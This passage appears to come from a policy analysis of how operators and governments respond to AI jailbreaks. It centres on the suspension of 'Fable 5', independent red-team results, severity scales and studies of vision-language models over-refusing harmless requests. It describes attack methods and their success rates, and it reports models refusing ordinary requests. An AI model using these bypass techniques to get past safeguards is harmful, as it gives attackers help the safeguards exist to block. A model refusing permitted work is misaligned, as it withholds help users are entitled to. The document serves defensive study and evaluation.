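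Anthropic rejected another jailbreak claim altogether. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had got Fable 5 to give useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals. It said a true jailbreak would have to defeat the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers.

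This definition is too narrow, because it counts only severe cases as jailbreaks. But the dispute raises a practical problem for testers. From launch, Fable 5 used fallback routing, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A tester on such a service may get an answer from the weaker model and report it as a failure of the stronger one.

### Could attackers get the same help elsewhere?

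Anthropic tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that other public models could find these vulnerabilities without any bypass.

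This is the strongest evidence against the suspension, because it suggests that the demonstrated answers did not add to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but at least one outsider agreed with its general conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report after receiving it from Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

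But the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to find, and doesn't show what the same technique would have found in harder code. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. An official who learned that a simple request had got past some of those safeguards could reasonably wonder whether a slightly different request would get past the rest.

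Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even though the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. That makes a serious breach less likely, but the testers had either missed the simple request that Amazon found or not thought it worth reporting.

Testing the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 could find was the way to settle the question. If the technique failed on those, officials would have had little reason to keep Fable 5 off the market. Running this test might justify a pause of a few days, particularly for a model that had been public for only three days, but the suspension lasted more than two weeks.

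### Could a repair or a narrower block have come first?

By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for the reported behaviour. It said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

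The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique. Anthropic did not publish a rate for reworded versions of it, which are the usual way around a new filter. It also did not say how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, only that it flags ordinary coding and debugging more often than before. The classifier is therefore a mitigation in the sense used for software flaws, and its effect on legitimate use is uncertain. Users had already complained before the suspension that the safeguards were too broad.

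David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in June that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government imposed the controls. Anthropic did not mention such a request in either of its statements. If Sacks is right, the government may have meant the order to force a repair. That would be a different argument for withdrawal, because a repair would have been possible.

A narrower restriction also seems to have been available on the first day. Anthropic was already routing some of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. It could have done the same with every request that involved finding flaws in code, and left Fable 5 available for other work. This would have annoyed programmers, and the classifier would have missed some requests. But Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so the narrow block and the full suspension would have left attackers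 with much the same help for those tasks.

Anthropic also had other ways to limit damage while it worked on a repair. It kept customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it monitored use to detect and stop successful attacks. After the hacker's claim, it said a review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. This is the company's own finding and covers only a few days, but it is some evidence that there was time for a repair.

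### What the suspension prevented and what it cost

Withdrawing a hosted model cuts off almost all access to it, because users never have the weights. On 12 June Anthropic could close Fable 5 within hours of receiving the letter. But Opus 4.8 and other companies' models remained available, so the suspension did not remove the ability Amazon had demonstrated. It prevented only possible misuse of Fable 5's stronger abilities, which no one had shown the technique could reach.

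The order on Mythos 5 is even harder to explain by the jailbreak, because approved users of that model already had fewer safeguards to bypass. Restricting it makes more sense if officials were worried about what the underlying model could do or who the approved users were. The government let Mythos 5, the less protected version, return to some US organisations four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. That sequence fits a policy of admitting known users, but it also means that the new classifier was not a condition for every kind of access.

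The suspension interrupted work for everyone who had begun using either model, including defenders who used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's foreign-born employees needed the company's models for their work. Integrators could reduce the damage by switching to Opus 4.8, but they had no warning and no date for Fable 5's return.

Anthropic's broadest objection was about precedent. It wrote that a narrow possible jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would essentially halt new releases from every leading developer.

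The objection is sound if the standard is "any working jailbreak". The government could have had a narrower rule in mind, such as removing a model when a jailbreak affects abilities that no other model has. That rule would spare most models, so it would not stop all releases. But the order did not state such a rule, and according to Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would not have met it.

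The argument for withdrawing Fable 5 fails on the published evidence. The bypass was real, and withdrawal did stop people from using it on that model. But other models gave the same help that the bypass was shown to produce, and a narrower restriction was available. At most, the evidence supports a short pause to test the bypass on harder code.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and set out in law. When the controls ended, the company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) interpreted these promises as an attempt to avoid similar interruptions in future. The promises should help officials check a claim such as Amazon's before acting on it, but they do not settle how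 serious a jailbreak must be to justify an order.

### Independent tests of Fable 5

Two groups tested Fable 5 after these events and published their results. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems for developers, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, whereas a reliable jailbreak of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

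FAR.AI published these results on 29 July, so they probably describe Fable 5 with the new classifier, and they can't show how strong the June safeguards were. They do raise a question of consistency, because if any bypass for cyberattacks were enough to remove a model, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be more obvious candidates than Fable 5, unless those two models' abilities are too weak to matter.

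The other test is larger and covers more kinds of harm. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated text attacks with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, and the testers had only ordinary access to the targets. Five models from different companies then judged the answers that an automatic scorer had flagged. An attack counted as successful if at least four judged the answer harmful.

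The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: software tries many rewordings and develops the promising ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion: one rewording, with no feedback from the target | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial test) | Not tested |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
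| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The difference was greatest in cybersecurity. Tree search and persuasion attacks in that category together succeeded 9.24 per cent of the time on Opus 4.8 but only 0.28 per cent on Fable 5 (four of about 1,450 attempts). None of the requests to develop exploits succeeded on Fable 5, compared with 21.9 per cent on Opus 4.8. However, 21.7 per cent of attempts to get misinformation from Fable 5 succeeded, the highest rate of the three models. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic had put its strongest filters around a few dangerous subjects. It supports the company's claim that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were unusually strong.

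Some of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It replied to 56.1 per cent of the attempts, compared with 91.0 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 9.74 and 10.13 per cent. Not answering a harmful request still prevents harm, but every request in this test was harmful, so the test could not measure how often Fable 5 fails to answer legitimate requests.

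The results also show a weakness of fallback routing. If a service blocks a cybersecurity request on Fable 5 and sends it to Opus 4.8, the attacker reaches a model that is much easier to jailbreak. That is acceptable only if the weaker model's answers are much less dangerous. Anthropic's own comparison suggests this depends on the task, since Opus 4.8 was just as useful as Fable 5 for the flaws in Amazon's report.

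Franco warns against reading too much into the exact rates. The tests did not include all the filters and monitoring on Anthropic's commercial services, which would probably lower the rates. Humans had not checked the judges' decisions on a large scale, and the automatic scorer may have missed some harmful answers. The attacks on Fable 5.1 also came from a newer attacking model, which could explain part of Fable 5.1's higher rates. None of the attacks used images.

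### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the dispute in June was about severity, which the two sides had no common way to describe. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

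Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available? The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
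- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get the technique? One that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example if a repair will take a long time.

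The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In this example, the jailbreak would have been severe just before then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

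The next table applies the draft to Amazon's technique and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak of the same model. The hypothetical jailbreak unlocks many kinds of expert-level attack, works on the first try and has already been posted online.

| | Amazon's technique | Imaginary universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if other models do the same | Highest |
| Breadth | Above zero, since it found several vulnerabilities | Highest |
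| Ease of weaponisation | Probably high, since the request was simple | Highest |
| Discoverability | Probably high, for the same reason | Highest |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The low rating of Amazon's technique depends entirely on the judgement that it added nothing to existing tools. If the same simple request had also found flaws that no other model could find, the other three scores would have counted in full, and the level could have been several steps higher. Officials and Anthropic needed a shared test most on this point. A scale can't replace that test, but it can make clear which fact they disagree about.

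A CJS-4 rating would support urgent action, while a CJS-0 rating would not have supported withdrawal. But a severity level does not measure how long a repair would take, what losses withdrawal would cause or whether a milder step would be enough. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The plan does not commit the company to withdrawing the model.

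A temporary withdrawal would probably be right for the hypothetical universal jailbreak. Fallback routing sends dangerous cybersecurity requests to a weaker model only if a classifier recognises them, and a universal jailbreak of the whole service would have to get past that classifier too. Until Anthropic had a classifier that recognised the attack, switching off the stronger model would be the only dependable way to keep attackers from using it. If the discoverer had kept the technique confidential, Anthropic could reasonably leave the model running for a short time while it worked on a defence.

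#### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a similar framework. Its four factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery (Kumari, *Explained*), which closely match Anthropic's. The Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws.

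A common method would help developers decide which reports to deal with first. But the Forum's members build the models that the framework would rate, so each has a reason to give its own jailbreaks low scores. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers already listen to outside researchers' reports but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for a repair and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave's organisation would benefit from more demand for outside testing, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. If governments are to base an order on a severity level, someone other than the developer should check the score for capability gain.

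### What carries over to images

Both frameworks cover cybersecurity, and applying them unchanged to images would produce bad results. Many tools can already make sexual pictures of real people, so a jailbreak that lets another model do so would add little or no capability, and Anthropic's scale could rate it CJS-0. Yet each new picture harms the person in it, as the many images from Grok did even though websites for undressing people in photographs already existed. Other models' ability to do the same is a good reason to treat a jailbreak as less serious when it reveals information attackers could get elsewhere, but not when the output itself injures someone.

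Fallback routing has the same limitation. Sending a cybersecurity request to a weaker model is safer because that model is worse at finding difficult flaws. But a weaker image generator can still make a convincing nude picture, so the service should refuse requests for one instead of passing them on.

For uploaded pictures, the closest equivalent to a narrow cybersecurity block is to switch off image input and keep the rest of the service running. This does not require a classifier to recognise the attack, so if the attack needs a picture, it is a stronger alternative to full withdrawal than Anthropic had for a text jailbreak.

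The new classifier's 99 per cent success rate may not hold for images. A user could upload a screenshot of code instead of typing it, and Anthropic has not reported how well the classifier handles this. Before restoring a suspended model that accepts images, the developer should repeat the reported attack with its text in an image, and again with the request split between image and text. If the classifier fails those tests, the developer can restore the model for text input only.

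## Weighing refusals, filters and access limits against each other

An operator that learns of a public bypass can make the model refuse more, filter more requests or let fewer people use the function. The table compares these three options. "Refusals" covers both refusal training and defensive prompts.

| | Refusals | Filters | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Hours for a prompt, usually weeks for new weights | Minutes for a new threshold, weeks for a new classifier | Minutes to close a function, longer to start vetting users |
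| Who can apply it | Prompt: any operator. Training: whoever holds the weights | Any operator, around its own product | Any operator, for its own users; governments by order |
| Cost to harmless users | Falls mostly on people with sensitive questions | Falls on requests that resemble harmful ones | Falls on everyone who loses the function |
| Running cost | Almost none | From under 1 per cent of computing to several times the cost of an answer | Little computing, but staff time and lost sales |
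| Resistance to new attacks | Low to moderate | Moderate | High for full withdrawal, low if attackers can pay or register |
| Ease of reversal | Easy for a prompt, harder for weights | Easy | Easy technically, sometimes slow in practice |

In *MMJ-Bench*, fine-tuning a small VLM on VLGuard took under two hours on two GPUs, but collecting examples and checking that the retrained model still handles its other tasks takes much longer. A new classifier also needs data and tests, but it leaves the model unchanged, and Anthropic had one ready for Fable 5 within 18 days of the suspension. An operator can turn off a function in minutes only if someone has already built a switch for it.

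Trained refusals add no compute to a request, and a defensive prompt adds only a little text for the model to read. Filters vary far more in how much compute they add. Anthropic's probe and classifier add relatively little, whereas JailGuard, an older detector, makes the model answer several altered copies of each request and compares the answers.

Neither refusals nor filters rate highly for resistance, because adaptive attacks beat almost every defense that Nasr and colleagues tested. Filters rate slightly higher than refusals because they can also check the output and a developer can update them between model versions. Withdrawing a function from everyone works even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The strength of a limit that admits some users depends on how hard it is to become one of them, and X's subscriber limit required only a payment.

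Removing a prompt or a filter restores the old behaviour immediately. A developer can also reload the old weights, but loses the new version's other improvements. Restoring access to a function is technically as simple, but Fable 5 needed government approval to return.

The comparison's entries for the burden on harmless users are the hardest to defend. An access limit visibly affects everyone who used the function. Needless refusals and blocks are easier to overlook, and many tests of defences did not measure them.

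### Tests of safety and usefulness

*MMJ-Bench* was an early attempt to measure both on the same models. It ran six attacks and four defences on six open-weight VLMs from 2023 and early 2024, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the models answered ordinary questions about pictures. The table gives results for two of the models under an attack that rendered forbidden requests as text in pictures. An automatic classifier judged the answers to those requests.

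| Defence | LLaVA-1.5: attack success | LLaVA-1.5: usefulness | Qwen-VL: attack success | Qwen-VL: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 0.31 | 42.0% | 0.49 |
| VLGuard training | 0% | 0.31 | 33.0% | 0.50 |
| Adaptive AdaShield prompt | 0.6% | 0.15 | 0% | 0.50 |
| JailGuard filter | 38.5% | 0.29 | 9.0% | 0.25 |

No defence did best on both models. Training protected LLaVA with no measured loss of usefulness but barely helped Qwen-VL. The prompt protected both but halved LLaVA's usefulness. The fourth defence, CIDER, is a filter against optimised pixels, and it cut the average success of four such attacks from around 40 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. But JailGuard and CIDER each lowered average usefulness across the six models from 0.30 to about 0.19, probably because they blocked many ordinary pictures. Newer filters such as Anthropic's block far fewer requests, so these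 losses are a poor reason to reject filters in general.

An average score for ordinary questions can also hide needless refusals. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) asked why VLMs seemed both easy to attack and easy to defend. Two defences, VLGuard and AdaShield, had brought attack success close to zero on several public tests, but the defended models often refused when the researchers asked them to describe harmless pictures and answer harmless questions. The low attack success therefore came partly from a general tendency to refuse, which Guo and colleagues call over-prudence.

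Searching for refusal phrases can make a model look safer than it is. Guo and colleagues told undefended models to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry". Measured this way, attack success fell to near zero, although the instruction did nothing to stop the models from answering. On ordinary picture questions, the same search counted almost every reply from InternVL2 as a refusal, although the model's accuracy fell only slightly. Phrase searches and Llama Guard also agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on which attacks had succeeded.

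One proposal is to have a text-only language model check the request before the VLM answers. On LLaVA-1.5, this balanced safety and helpfulness better than further training the existing model on VLGuard. But even with a caption of the image and a prompt naming the likely danger, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 31 per cent of VLGuard's harmful questions about harmless pictures.

#### Over-refusal on newer models

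In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 vision-language models to describe pictures that contained harmful written instructions. A user might want such a description to report a threatening message or help its sender. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 refused 2.8 per cent. When the instructions in the pictures were harmless, both models almost always answered.

GPT-5 had a low refusal rate, but it seldom responded as the researchers wanted, which was to describe the picture and warn about the instruction without repeating it. It did this in 2.2 per cent of cases, and the best model, GPT-5-Nano, did so in 12.9 per cent. How much this matters depends on the product, since repeating a dangerous question is much less harmful than answering it. The pictures contained only rendered text, so the results may not apply to photographs.

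The best recent measurement of how an image alone affects refusals is in *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models with no added defence the same written requests with and without a blank white image. There were 100 neutral requests, 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 100 harmful ones. The percentages below are listed first without the image, then with it.

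| Model | Neutral requests refused | Harmless but sensitive requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

Adding an image that showed nothing made three of the four models refuse sensitive questions much more often. They may therefore refuse a harmless question about self-harm or privacy only because the user attached an image. The same image had the opposite effect on Pixtral-12B, an open-weight model, raising the share of harmful requests it answered from 48 to 81 per cent. That resembles the earlier blank-image result for LLaVA.

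The extra refusals on the three models did prevent some harmful answers. To compare the two effects, Zhang and colleagues give a break-even formula:

k = ((1 − π) / π) × (increase in needless refusals / decrease in harmful answers).

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, and k is how many times worse a harmful answer must be than a needless refusal for the change to be worthwhile. If one in ten sensitive-sounding requests is harmful, k is 9 × 51/18, or about 26, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9 × 34/5, or about 61, for GPT-4o mini. A working recipe for a nerve agent is easily that much worse than a needless refusal, but an insulting joke probably isn't. An operator can use the same formula to decide whether to tighten a filter.

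The extra refusals are unlikely to reflect a sensible judgement of risk. Changing the blank image from white to black raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals by 22 points, though the colour has no bearing on the request. Telling the models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase on three models and made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more. Even with no image attached, adding the instruction "Respond to the text of the request" raised that model's refusals from 14 to 24 per cent. Integrators should therefore retest harmless requests after any change to a prompt, even one unrelated to safety.

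The main sample covered only deception and harassment, and a second sample of 300 requests in ten categories suggested that the main one had understated the downside. The images were mostly blank, so real photographs could have a larger or smaller effect.

### What a limit on attempts buys

Filters and access limits can make up for each other's weaknesses. If a harmful request passes a filter with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

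1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5 per cent, an attacker has a 14 per cent chance of success in 3 attempts, 51 per cent in 14 and 95 per cent in 60. A limit of 3 attempts therefore cuts the success rate of an attacker who would otherwise make 60 from 95 to 14 per cent. To achieve the same without a limit, the operator would need a filter that let through 0.26 per cent of attempts instead of 5 per cent.

The operator should limit the number of blocked attempts each user can make, since a limit on all requests would also stop people who upload many ordinary pictures. If the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests and the service pauses uploads after three blocks in a day, someone who sends 20 ordinary pictures has about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the limit. But a nurse who asks about overdoses all day may reach it quickly, because the filter is likely to make the same mistake about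 each of her questions.

An attacker with 20 accounts gets 60 attempts despite the limit, which brings the chance of success back to 95 per cent. A single account that gets three new attempts a day reaches the same total in 20 days, so the count should carry over from day to day.

#### When attempts are not independent

Some harmful requests are much easier to get through than others, so an attacker who has failed several times is more likely to have a hard one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this by giving each request its own chance of success, θ, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The average chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

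1 − B(α, β + n) / B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function and α and β set the shape of the curve. In each row of the next table, the first attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time on average.

| How the chance varies between requests | 3 attempts | 14 attempts | 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance | 14% | 51% | 95% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 1.9 | 10% | 21% | 31% |
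| One request in ten has a 50% chance, the rest have none | 9% | 10% | 10% |

When some requests get through more easily than others, repeated attempts help the attacker less, so limiting attempts prevents fewer jailbreaks. In the last row, cutting attempts from 60 to 3 lowers the success rate only from 10 to 9 per cent. The operator would do better to find out which requests get through easily and train the filter on them.

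Real services probably lie between the extremes. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also says attack success grows slowly with repeated attempts because of differences between requests, though it disputes earlier claims that the growth follows an exact mathematical law. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of the 477 successful tree-search attacks on Fable 5 succeeded at the first step. Stopping every attacker after that step would have prevented the other 230, slightly less than half.

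Repeating a request unchanged can also work, because the model chooses its words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that this produced harmful answers to about half of the requests according to an automatic judge, and to 42 per cent according to an informal manual check. The figure was 100 per cent when every answer without a refusal phrase was counted as harmful.

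### Why stacked defences overlap

Differences between requests also make layers of defence less effective together. If two layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For the earlier example of two checks that each miss 10 per cent, the combined rate rises from 1 per cent if ρ is 0 to 5.5 per cent if ρ is 0.5. An operator who simply multiplied the failure rates would underestimate the risk more than fivefold.

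In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven text defences around Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023. The defences included a guard model, two probes and a defensive prompt, and any one of them could block a request. They used software to search for attacks on each defence separately and then on all seven together. Because the guard model stopped nearly everything in this test, they also tested the other six without it.

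| Six layers without the guard model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 74% |
| Best single layer | 65% |
| Product of the six separate rates | 14% |
| Requests that got past all six when tested separately | 47% |
| Attack on the six layers together | 57% |

The product of the separate rates is much too low, partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts those refusals six times. The same requests also tended to get past every layer, and differences between requests accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. No pair of defences failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same attack on the undefended model. The shared weakness therefore seems to come mostly from requests that the model readily answers, though the experiment could not rule out smaller overlaps between particular defences.

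Adding layers to the guard model made the system refuse far more harmless requests. The guard alone cut attack success to 3 per cent, and all seven layers cut it to 2 per cent, a difference too small to be reliable. The undefended model refused 8 per cent of a set of harmless requests, compared with 26 per cent with the guard alone and 83 per cent with all seven layers. Of the 100 harmless requests, the full stack refused 23 that no single layer had refused, probably because some layers changed the text or the model's state that other layers then checked.

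These rates would not apply to a current VLM with better filters. Even the guard model's lead depended on the attack, since it let through 19 per cent of those written by another language model. The experiment is still a good reason to attack the complete system before relying on it. It also favours layers that use different information, such as an input check and a classifier for the finished picture.

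### Three operators

If a newspaper reports that a certain kind of uploaded picture sometimes makes a popular vision-language model give forbidden answers, the right response depends on which controls the operator has and how much harm one answer can do.

#### A developer that hosts its own model

On the first day, the developer should repeat the attack many times from an ordinary account. If a single answer could injure someone or give attackers serious help they can't get elsewhere, the developer should switch off image input on the server. For cyberattacks, a severity scale can help with this decision. If the bypass is less harmful, the developer can leave uploads open, lower the filter's threshold and limit the number of blocked attempts.

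In the first month, the developer can generate variations of the attack and train a classifier that reads the picture, the request and the answer together. It should then pay people to attack the repaired service and have someone check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions. The tests should also include harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with and without pictures.

At the next model version, the developer can add the same examples to refusal training. Because refusals can change sharply between versions, the developer should keep the filter until new attacks on the complete service show that the filter is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a blank image raised refusals of sensitive but harmless questions by 8, 1 and 28 points in three generations of one open-weight family, from oldest to newest.

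The developer should set the conditions for lifting a restriction when it imposes the restriction. If 3,000 varied attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.1 per cent. Even at that rate, 60 independent attempts would have about a 6 per cent chance of at least one success, which may be acceptable for rude pictures but not for sexual images of real people. The developer can reopen uploads to a small share of users first, then loosen the stricter threshold as attacks become rarer.

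#### An integrator

An integrator should try the reported attack on its own product on the first day. If customers can manage without pictures, switching off image uploads is the most dependable step. An app that describes photographs for blind users needs uploads, so its operator should add a short defensive prompt and a check on the model's answers. If serious failures continue, the operator should suspend the feature.

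During the first month, the integrator should compare a few prompts and filters on the same attacks and harmless requests, and choose the simplest combination that works. It should also stop sending pictures the model doesn't need, such as a logo attached to every question. This alone could prevent many needless refusals on some models.

The integrator should repeat these tests on a new model version before moving to it, and lift its restriction when its own product passes, since the developer's announcement may refer to a different app or filter. The hosted model can change without notice, so the integrator should also repeat a small set of tests regularly and keep the switch for image uploads.

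#### A small firm with an open-weight model

A small firm might run Qwen3-VL-8B on its own server to read invoices. The firm controls the weights but may have nobody who can judge whether new training worked. On the first day, it should limit access to the employees who need the tool. An altered invoice can still arrive from outside, so an employee should approve any payment the model suggests.

In the first month, the firm can add one guard model that handles images and test it on a few hundred of its own documents. Stacking every free filter would probably block too many of those documents. Fine-tuning on a public safety set is cheap, but the contrast between LLaVA and Qwen-VL shows how much the result depends on the model, so a firm that can't test for needless refusals should not fine-tune.

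Whoever installs a new model version should first test it on the old attacks and a sample of real invoices, and keep a copy of the previous version. The firm can reopen a public upload page once the complete system passes the same tests. It has no reason to lift the limit on the internal tool, because people outside the firm never needed access to it.
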